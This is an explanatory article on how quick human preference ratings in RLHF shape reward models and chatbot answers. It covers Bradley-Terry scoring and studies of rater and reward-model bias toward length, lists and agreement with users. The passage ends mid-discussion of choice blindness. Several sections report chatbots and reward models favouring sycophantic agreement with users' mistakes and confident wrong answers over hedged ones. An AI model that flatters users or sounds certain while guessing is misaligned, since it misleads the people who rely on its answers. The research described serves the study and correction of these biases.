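# How quick human ratings shape reward models and chatbot answers

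## How human ratings train a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers adopted the method because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. What the chatbot learns therefore depends on what people notice when they compare answers and how long they have to look.

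Suppose a user asks how many times the hands of a clock overlap in 24 hours. Answer A has a bold heading, gives the number 24 with the explanation that the minute hand passes the hour hand once every hour, and ends with an offer to draw a diagram. Answer B is a single line that gives the number 22 and the reason that the hands meet about every 65 minutes. B is right. In the two hours between eleven and one o'clock, the hands meet only once, at twelve. This happens twice a day, so the total is 22 rather than 24.

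A rater is anyone who judges chatbot answers, whether a paid worker or a user of the product. In one minute, a rater can read both answers and see that A is fuller and better laid out, but finding the mistake takes a sketch, a watch or some arithmetic. We assume, for illustration, that 60 in 100 raters choose A. Each choice produces a preference label, a record of which answer the rater preferred. The second model, called the reward model, learns from these labels to give every answer a score.

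### Three steps of training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and trained the model in three steps.

The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers that people have written. The training set held about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user sends). Before this step, a language model trained on web text only continues whatever text it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; September 2026 edition) gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model without this later training, was given a sentence to continue about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George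 W. Bush, then went on to write about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the full course of later training, answered in two sentences.

Next, contractors ranked several of the language model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer. A reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that produces a single number for each prompt and answer.

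In the last step, the chatbot writes answers to another set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts for this step. They had no human labels, so at this stage the contractors' judgement reached the chatbot only through the reward model's scores.

Left to itself, such an algorithm would chase high scores wherever it found them, including in odd corners where the reward model is mistaken. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

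average score − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the starting model's. Lambert multiplies the KL penalty by β, so a larger β keeps the chatbot closer to the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a mathematical study of why chatbots come to agree with users' mistakes, divides the penalty by β instead, so a larger β makes training favour high-scoring answers more strongly over the model's original behaviour. Both conventions describe the same trade-off, but a reader has to check which one a paper uses.

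Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved chatbot's answers and fitting a new reward model to them. One shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the chatbot directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model.

The method worked well by the standards of 2022. Contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, an untuned model of the same size, 85 per cent of the time. Raters who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the result does not just reflect the habits of one small team. InstructGPT also invented less. On tasks where the answer should have stayed within a supplied text, 21 per cent of its outputs contained invented information, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Training on human ratings can thus make a chatbot more accurate, but Ouyang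 and colleagues found that InstructGPT still made up facts and gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

### From a 60 per cent preference to a score

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one of them. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

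The predicted probability that a rater will prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' reward scores. Scores of 3.41 and 3.00 therefore give the same probability as 0.41 and 0. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

The score difference is the natural logarithm of the preference odds. For the clock question, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the difference is ln 1.5, about 0.41. For a preference of 90 per cent, the odds are 9 to 1 and the difference is ln 9, about 2.20.

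Training finds this difference by minimizing a loss. For each label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. With 60 labels for A and 40 for B, a reward model that scores the two answers equally has an average loss of 0.693. Scoring A higher by 0.41 lowers the loss to 0.673, the minimum for these labels, while scoring A higher by 2.20 raises it to 0.984 because the model is overconfident. The best-fitting reward model therefore scores the wrong answer, A, 0.41 above the right one. This is the correct result for its task, which was to predict the raters' choices, and it matches their 60–40 split exactly.

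The gap measures how lopsided the vote was, not how much better A is. If 90 raters in 100 slightly preferred one layout to another, the model would assign a gap of 2.20, more than five times the gap for the clock question. Some interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer an answer. Lambert describes an early one with an eight-point scale, but its designers reduced the ratings to a binary choice before training the reward model.

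### What the developer wants and what the score predicts

What the developer wants, what a rater approves in the time available, and what the reward model predicts the rater will approve can all differ. In the example, the developer wants the answer 22, but the raters, with a minute each, favour 24 by 60 to 40. The reward model's prediction may not match that vote, because in practice the model has to generalise from some thousands of comparisons to answers that no rater has seen.

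The gaps between the reward model's prediction, raters' approval and correctness have different causes and remedies. More labels of the same kind bring the prediction closer to what raters approve. They do not bring approval closer to correctness when many raters err in the same direction, because a shared bias does not average out. A thousand one-minute votes on the clock question would only make the estimate of 60 per cent more precise.

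Preference labels do not certify that an answer is true. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. Shapira and colleagues contrast preference-based rewards with rewards that track correctness directly, such as a proof checker. A checker favours wrong answers only if someone specified it badly, whereas a 'preference' reward model's bias towards them is "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution" and should be traced to the ratings.

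A rater gives a quick rating after a first reading, without checking the answer's claims. For a deliberate rating, the rater has time, criteria, sources or help that make it possible to check them. The rater who draws the clock face before voting is rating deliberately. Taking longer does not by itself make a rating deliberate, since a rater can spend ten minutes on an answer's tone and never check its arithmetic.

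Quick ratings often come from effort-minimising design, meaning design that reduces the reading, checking and thinking asked of a user or rater. The phrase is a description, not an established technical term. Raters may get a thumbs-up button, or two answers side by side and a single click to choose between them. Lambert shows examples of both, from an Allen Institute for AI demonstration site and from ChatGPT, and remarks that researchers have done very little work on the effect of small interface changes. For users, the answer itself saves effort, since it may offer a ready conclusion and require no further reading. Saving raters effort changes the evidence that the reward model learns from, while saving users effort changes what the product does, often for the better, as with answer B, which is both shorter and correct. The two overlap when a user clicks a thumb under an answer that was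 pleasant to read and the developer trains on that click.

### Human ratings beside AI judges and automatic checks

InstructGPT's reward came from human comparisons, but developers now have other sources. Lambert divides current post-training, meaning all training after the initial pass over web text, into supervised fine-tuning, preference training such as RLHF, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last of these, a program compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. This method suits the clock question, since a program that checks for the number 22 would give answer A no reward, however well written it is. Advice, summaries and letters have no answer key, so developers choose between human raters and AI judges, which are language models that compare or score answers in a rater's place.

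Lambert estimates that a preference label costs about a dollar or more from a human, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, but less than a cent from a leading AI model. At a wage of 20 dollars an hour, a dollar buys at most three minutes of a rater's time, and less if the company that supplies the raters takes a cut.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training method that largely replaces human raters. DeepSeek used rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it dropped the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human annotation, and had the chatbot itself act as judge, guided by rubrics (written lists of criteria). The judge still required some human work, which the report describes as "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The report's account of the judge does not state how many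 annotations were used or how long annotators spent on them, and the claim that the scoring is highly robust comes from DeepSeek itself.

A judge model that is not checked against human preferences can reward bad answers, as *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) shows. The developers of this model for Indian languages wanted to extend reinforcement learning beyond tasks with checkable answers, so they trained a judge that reads two responses, scores their helpfulness and ranks them. They compared its verdicts with labels from other models but did not validate it against the preferences of people who use these languages. After they trained the chatbot against this judge, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6 to 24.5 per cent on tasks that called for output in English, and the model often copied out the Indic source text instead. The developers left the experiment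 out of the released model. The result shows that training on a faulty score can make a chatbot's answers much worse, but it does not show that human labels would have prevented this.

Human comparisons can also train a model to write the grading criteria for each question. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a research paper rather than a product report, did this using people's choices between long reports. With human preferences as the only reward, the criteria identified the report people had preferred in 64.6 and 64.8 per cent of test pairs for the two models tried. Adding a format reward and an AI judge's reward raised this to 65.2 and 65.7 per cent. Most of the accuracy therefore came from human preferences, though the test itself measured agreement with people.

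Lambert concludes that AI feedback has not completely replaced human data across the industry. The chip maker NVIDIA, for example, has trained models on both human preference labels from the data supplier Scale AI and feedback from language models, and leading laboratories guard their human data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. The clock question is an exception, and Lambert himself lists several biases that human raters share, including preferences for flattery and wordiness.

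According to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. As of 2026, he also knows of no open model whose developers have published all their human preference data together with the methods they used to collect it. Without such records, outsiders cannot tell how many of the labels were quick ratings.

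## What decides a quick rating

In the clock question, a rater sees the attractions of answer A on a first reading but finds its mistake only by checking. Most qualities of an answer are likewise either visible at once or found only by checking. Length, layout, fluency and a confident tone are visible at once, and so is agreement with any opinion the user has voiced. To check a fact, the rater needs a source or must already know the answer, and to check an argument, the rater must go through its steps again. Omissions are even harder to catch because nothing in the text marks them. If an answer about a medicine fails to mention a dangerous combination, only a rater who knows the subject will notice. Raters also differ in what they see at once. Someone who has met the clock puzzle before sees that 24 is wrong as quickly as others see the bold heading.

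Judging an answer by its visible qualities is often reasonable. A longer answer may cover more of what the user needs, and a badly written one is hard to use even if it is correct. But raters may rely on these qualities instead of checking the answer, and two 2023 experiments tried to measure to what extent they do.

### Errors that raters overlook

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had two groups of crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) judge the same 900 texts. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, straying off topic or stating something false. The other group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important. The researchers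 then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

Refusals lowered the rating most, and much more than false statements or distortions of the material in the request. Refusals are also easier to spot at a glance than false statements, which is reflected in how often the people marking errors agreed. Their agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. The differences in how much each error lowered the rating do not alone prove that raters overlooked falsehoods, because a rater who had checked every fact might still penalize a refusal most for leaving the user with nothing.

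To test whether raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues replaced one text in some pairs with the same model's answer to a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced text lower more than 97 per cent of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. But the people marking errors also reported more factual errors in the misplaced texts, even though a mismatched prompt doesn't make a true statement false and they had been told to judge facts in absolute terms. The researchers suspect that raters form a first impression of the whole text, which then influences their search for particular errors.

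In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the models answer in an authoritative or a cautious tone, and checked 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for authoritative texts. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts with an ordinary tone, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

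Overall scores also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68, but that doesn't establish whether a firm tone raises the score or good answers tend to sound firm. Hosking and colleagues varied the raters' task and the answers' tone but not the time available, so their experiments show that a shallow cue influenced the ratings, but not that haste caused this.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors in the answers they asked people to compare. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited the results by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Some versions were right, and others contained false statements, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. For a question about dealing with stress, the version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and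 a practice called Floga, a mix of flute-playing and yoga. A crowd of 377 raters made 5,280 comparisons, and 20 experts, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200.

The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Ratings start at 1,000, and the difference between two of them predicts how often one version should win, with a tie counting as half a win:

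expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

This is the Bradley-Terry model on another scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The table gives some of the ratings from Wu and Aji, including those from GPT-4 as judge.

| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
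| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Grammatical mistakes only, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

The crowd ranked the long correct answer first, but it rated the long answer with major errors 55 points above the short correct one, which gives the wrong answer an expected score of 58 per cent. The experts reversed this order, giving the short correct answer an expected score of 69 per cent. But even they rated long answers with several minor errors level with short correct ones. The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, which are hard to tell from correct details without looking them up.

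The crowdworkers' ratings all stayed fairly close to 1,000, which suggests indecision more than a preference for errors. Asking about accuracy separately did not solve the problem. Crowdworkers gave short answers with major errors an accuracy rating of 955 and short correct answers 963, so a separate heading for accuracy, as in a rubric, is not enough to make raters check whether an answer is correct.

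In this experiment, crowdworkers had to wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice, while the experts took about 20 minutes to make ten comparisons. Wu and Aji did not vary the time within either group, and the experts also had more education, so the results cannot show how much of the experts' advantage came from taking more time.

### What people say they value and what they reward

Later work confirms that length matters but complicates the explanation. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how much they cared about several qualities of AI answers. They then talked to chatbots and rated, from 1 to 100, up to four answers to each opening prompt. Of the seven qualities in the analysis, participants cared most about helpfulness and factual, informative content,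 which averaged 89.6 and 88.7. The survey had no question about length.

Length nevertheless had the strongest association with the ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, after controlling for the model that wrote them and their position on the screen, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. The figure was 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with ratings 2.14 points lower. The median answer was only 57 words long, so many of the longer answers may have scored higher because they covered more of the question.

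Participants also said how factual and informative they found the answer they had rated highest. Longer answers seemed more factual and informative to them, but the density of numbers and names made almost no difference. A rater who values facts may therefore reward length without seeing a conflict. However, the question asked about factuality and informativeness together, and a longer answer can be more informative. Chen and colleagues measured features of the wording and did not check whether the answers were true, so they cannot say how often raters missed a mistake because an answer was long.

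If people know what they want, those who rank a quality highly should give it more weight in their ratings than others do. The researchers first measured each quality by a simple feature of the text, such as the density of numbers and names for factual content. They found no clear link on average, with a mean effect of 0.09 rating points and a standard error of 0.08. This could mean that people don't know what they want, or that the text features were poor measures of the qualities. The researchers therefore tried another measure, based on how other participants had perceived the model that wrote each answer. With this measure, people who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models with a reputation for it, with a mean effect of 0.93 points.

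About 24 per cent of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7 per cent asked for shorter ones. The true shares are probably higher, because the software that searched the comments caught only about a fifth of such requests. Participants who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight when rating answers in others.

Raters know roughly which qualities they like, but they seem to infer those qualities partly from length and layout. The reasons they gave for their choices matched the qualities they perceived better than they matched the measurable features of the text. These findings count against the view that raters profess one set of values and follow another. The stated reasons still deserve some caution, since people can explain choices they never made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. The analysis covers what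 people rewarded and did not measure how long they took to decide.

### Agreement with the user

A rater can also see whether an answer takes the user's side. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the effect of this in preference labels that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, had collected for training. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features. Besides agreement with the user's beliefs, Sharma and colleagues included authority, empathy, truthfulness and conciseness. They then fitted a formula in which every feature adds to or subtracts from the difference between the two answers:

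P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Here φ is 1 if answer A shows more of the feature, −1 if answer B does and 0 if they are level, and α is the weight inferred from the raters' choices. Using 23 describable features, the formula predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in pairs outside the fitted data. This was nearly as accurate as a neural-network reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same labels, which predicted about 72 per cent.

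No single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50 to 56 per cent, which is a score difference of about 0.24 in the Bradley-Terry model. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, although it did not rank first in every version of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, but the truthfulness labels were GPT-4's opinion rather than the result of fact-checking.

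Sharma and colleagues then tested raters on 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the user's mistake, with an explanation, and one that argued persuasively for it. Five raters judged each pair, without access to the internet or other fact-checking tools. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The answers that agreed with the user were unusually strong, because the researchers had selected each from 4,096 attempts with the help of a reward model. Flattery probably doesn't explain the errors, since the raters were not the users who held the false beliefs. They had to judge the arguments from the text alone, and the experiment had no comparison group with access to sources.

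*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Meta, questions how much of the pull towards agreement is a fault, since agreeing is the right response when the user is right. The researchers used an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it. In tests, the grader's verdicts matched human ones about 92 per cent of the time. For each dataset, the researchers calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable one.

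This margin was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used. It was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a set of comparisons from annotators in five countries. In all three, the most common outcome was that both answers agreed with the user equally.

Raters' preference for agreement varied with the kind of claim the user made. In the Anthropic data, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim, but by only 3.4 points when the user held an invalid view on a moral or interpersonal matter. Much of the apparent preference for agreement in these labels may therefore have been a preference for correct answers. That explanation does not fit the Chatbot Arena votes, where visitors favoured the more agreeable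 answer by 23.4 points on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, against 14.2 on valid factual claims. Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, by 2.3 points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of the contrast to what each project asked its raters to do. Arena visitors pick the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment annotators may be prompted to think about values as they judge. The three groups also saw different questions and answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the instructions. It does show that the preference for agreement varies widely between sets of ratings, so a claim about "human feedback" in general needs to name the dataset. Neither this analysis nor the work of Sharma and colleagues varied how long raters looked at the answers.

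### The same choice three days later

A preference label records a person's choice at one moment, and the same person might choose differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this. The study was about chatbot memory, the information a chatbot keeps about a user between conversations. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, and only one answer in each pair drew on facts about them. They could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. The whole task, including assembling a personal profile, took about half an hour, so participants can have spent at most a few minutes on each pair.

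Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 68.0 per cent of cases. They repeated their choice 73.9 per cent of the time when they had first called an answer much better, and 58.6 per cent of the time when they had preferred it only slightly.

These percentages come from small samples, with 34 of 46 strong preferences and 17 of 29 slight ones. If we treat the 29 slight preferences as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 41 to 74 per cent and overlaps the interval for strong preferences. The direction of the difference is plausible, and the researchers took it seriously enough to test their reward model only on clear preferences. But ten people are too few to establish how stable ratings are in general.

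A rater can also be consistent without being accurate. Someone who is always swayed by a bold heading will make the same choice three days later, while someone who wavers between two equally good answers has made no mistake. Wavering only adds noise to the ratings, but a consistent preference for headings becomes a shared bias if other raters have it too.

### Time spent waiting for an answer

None of the work so far had raters judge the same answers under short and long time limits. Two studies examined the effect of time, but only the time the chatbot took.

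In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people in the United States to a chatbot that paused for 2, 9 or 20 seconds before its first word. Everyone used GPT-4o, and the text appeared at the same speed after the pause. Participants completed three tasks, such as inventing a slogan or improving a letter to a friend, and rated the assistant from 1 to 7. On average, they rated its usefulness 6.44 after nine-second pauses and 6.19 after two-second pauses. They also rated the answers as more thoughtful after the longer pauses, with averages of 6.09 at nine seconds and 6.11 at twenty, compared with 5.76 at two.

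The gain in usefulness was a quarter of a point. It did not grow with the wait, since the 20-second group did not differ reliably from either of the others. Neither trust ratings nor the number of prompts people sent changed with the delay. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 31 per cent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, while about 45 per cent said it made little or no difference. People thus gave some credit for apparent deliberation, although the model did no extra work during the pause.

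*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a field study by the three researchers who analysed PRISM, qualifies this result. It used data from compar:IA, a French government site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. To save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer when a visitor entered a prompt that the same model had already answered. A random draw decided between a replay and a fresh answer. Replays took a median of 0.3 seconds to appear in full, while fresh answers took a median of 4.3 seconds.

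Visitors to the site voted on 265 stored texts in two forms, with identical wording. The texts won 57 per cent of their decisive votes when visitors watched them being written, and 29 per cent when they appeared all at once as a replay. Visitors also called the replayed texts superficial more often, by 12.2 percentage points, and incorrect more often, by 7.0 points. As with the misplaced texts that Hosking and colleagues used, a complaint about facts can follow from a poor impression of the whole. Ten prompts accounted for 62 per cent of the answers eligible for a replay, and many were short questions such as the capital of France, so the size of the effect may differ for longer or harder requests.

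The data don't show why instant answers lose. Visitors may take unfolding text as a sign of effort, or may find it easier to follow than a block that appears all at once. Across about 324,000 conversations, answers that took longer than usual for their length did not win detectably more often, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points from doubling the wait.

The nine-second result comes from a different setting, so this does not flatly contradict it. Tan and colleagues delayed the first word and asked for a score at the end of the session. On compar:IA, neither answer appears until both models have begun to reply, so visitors wait equally long for the first word of each and cannot favor either model for the pause when they vote.

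## How a reward model learns the raters' shortcuts

A preference label records which answer the rater chose, but not whether the rater checked it. The reward model learns from checked and unchecked choices together, so the share of raters who check can determine which answer gets the higher score.

Take a plain, correct answer and a polished, wrong one. We assume, for illustration, that raters who check the claims pick the correct answer 95 per cent of the time, while those who do not check pick it 35 per cent of the time. If raters check in a share c of comparisons, the correct answer wins with probability

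0.95c + 0.35(1 − c) = 0.35 + 0.60c

The last column of the table gives the score difference that a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn from these votes.

| Comparisons in which the rater checks | Wins for the correct answer | Correct answer's score minus polished answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | −0.62 |
| 20% | 47% | −0.12 |
| 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 65% | +0.62 |
| 100% | 95% | +2.94 |

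The reward model scores the wrong answer higher when 20 per cent of raters check and the right answer higher when 50 per cent do, though neither answer has changed. The tipping point depends on the assumed rates. If raters who do not check picked the correct answer only 20 per cent of the time, 40 per cent of raters would have to check for the two answers to score equally. Under the original assumptions, the 60–40 vote for the wrong answer to the clock question would mean that only about 8 per cent of raters had checked.

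### Random error and shared bias

Raters also make errors that favour neither answer, for instance by clicking the wrong button. Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer the better of two answers, but random slips reverse 20 per cent of the labels. Out of 100 labels, the better answer keeps 64 of its 80 votes and gains 4 of the other 20, which leaves it with 68. The score difference falls from 1.39 to 0.75 but keeps its sign. In general, if p is the true share of votes for an answer and e the share of labels that slips reverse, then

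recorded share − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

Random mistakes pull the vote towards a tie, but they cannot reverse the majority unless they flip more than half the labels. More labels help because the reward model can estimate the reduced difference more precisely. But the unchecked votes in the first example all favour the polished answer, so they can give it a majority even when the other answer is better.

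A shared bias also spreads to answers that nobody has rated. A typical reward model converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score as a weighted sum:

r = w·h + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If raters prefer longer answers on many topics, training gives more weight to whatever in h increases with length, so a long answer on a new topic also scores higher. This creates a reward gap, a difference in average score between answers that have a feature and answers that lack it.

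A very small number of labels can create such a gap. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled, and removed those that contained lists or bold text. They then added pairs that differed only in formatting, and always labelled the formatted answer as better. They tested each resulting reward model on 200 similar pairs.

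Without the added pairs, the reward model chose the version with a list 51 per cent of the time. It chose the list 71.5 per cent of the time when the added pairs made up 0.14 per cent of the data, and 77.5 per cent of the time when they made up 0.7 per cent, or about 500 pairs at most. For bold text, the same 0.7 per cent raised the rate at which the model chose the bold version from 57.5 to 88 per cent.

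The bias was easy to learn here because every planted label reinforced it and the rest of the data contained no counterexamples. In votes from Chatbot Arena, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found lists in 38.8 per cent of the preferred answers and 31.7 per cent of the others. A few hundred biased labels would probably have less effect among so many mixed examples.

### Reward models compared with people

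A reward model that favours lists may just be reproducing what people like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of reward models and people on the same matched pairs of answers to find where they differ. The study covered five features: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to add more of it, then rewrote the results to remove it. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, so that both answers carried any side effects of rewriting.

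Three people judged each pair and gave written reasons, which took about three or four minutes. The researchers themselves judged the pairs on vagueness, which required technical knowledge. Across the five features, the four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of comparisons.

Reward models chose the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time, about as often as people did, but the two differed on length and jargon. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time, compared with 33.7 per cent for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.9 per cent. Their choices on jargon were close to an even split, so their error was failing to reflect people's dislike of it.

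Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data. Answers with a list won 65.5 per cent of the time against answers without one. Answers with jargon won 54.4 per cent of the time against answers without it, a score difference of only 0.18 in the Bradley-Terry model. On the matched pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers suggest that reward models amplify slight imbalances in their data. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with planted labels shows that an imbalance can cause a bias, but the 2,500 pairs show only that an imbalance was present.

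To correct the reward models, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, and trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.7 percentage points for vagueness and 17.0 for jargon. It fell by 3.4 points for length, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −17.8 to +11.0, so the training may have had no effect there. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and agreement, which the models had not favoured more than people did, but these changes were also within the margin of error. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

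### Biases that survive in newer models

Developers have known about the preference for length for years, and some now select their training data to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this has worked in five reward models. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one was from the Allen Institute for AI, and one was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

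The length test used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words and a padded correct one of about 477. A reward model without a length bias should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, padded or not. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was unpadded, but often picked it when it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded, apparently because attempts to remove a bias toward long answers had overcorrected.

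The reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy at choosing it over a direct wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Training a chatbot on such scores could teach it to sound certain when it is guessing.

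To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model got right when the user offered no opinion. They then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models favoured that answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the model. This agreement cannot count as good judgement, because the models had scored the right answer highest without the suggestion.

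The researchers' correction works on h, the list of numbers behind the score. They average h over examples with a feature, subtract the average over examples without it, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p that represents the feature. They then remove the part of h that lies along p:

h′ = h − (p·h)p

The correction reduced the biases for length and against hedging, and mean accuracy on a general test stayed within a percentage point of its original 70.1 per cent. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and score dropped from 0.61 to 0.07. But removing a bias did not make the reward models much better at finding correct answers. When they chose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the share of correct choices rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

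The researchers could not use the method to reduce sycophantic agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses. The reward models seem to represent agreement much as they represent signals that help them judge correctness, so a simple subtraction removes both.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) adjust the weights w instead, and choose which features to correct for each new set of answers. They tested five reward models, none from the group above, on RM-Bench-Hard, a test designed to catch reward models that judge by style. The correction raised the models' average accuracy from 52.5 per cent, barely above chance, to 60.8 per cent, so they still picked the worse answer in about four pairs out of ten.

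Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce a reward model's preference for formatting by deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists. This removed 57 per cent of their data and made the model less accurate. They had more success training the model to produce separate scores for quality and formatting, then discarding the formatting score. This reduced its preference for lists from 92.5 per cent to between 54 and 57 per cent, and the best versions lost no accuracy.

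### Choices that raters do not recognise

All these repairs assume that the labels contain a real preference underneath the bias. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, questions this with experiments on choice blindness. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's preference data. After half of the comparisons, they saw a page with only the answer they had chosen and explained their choice. In four of these ten trials, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice.

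Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 per cent, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen a passage about why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant was then shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

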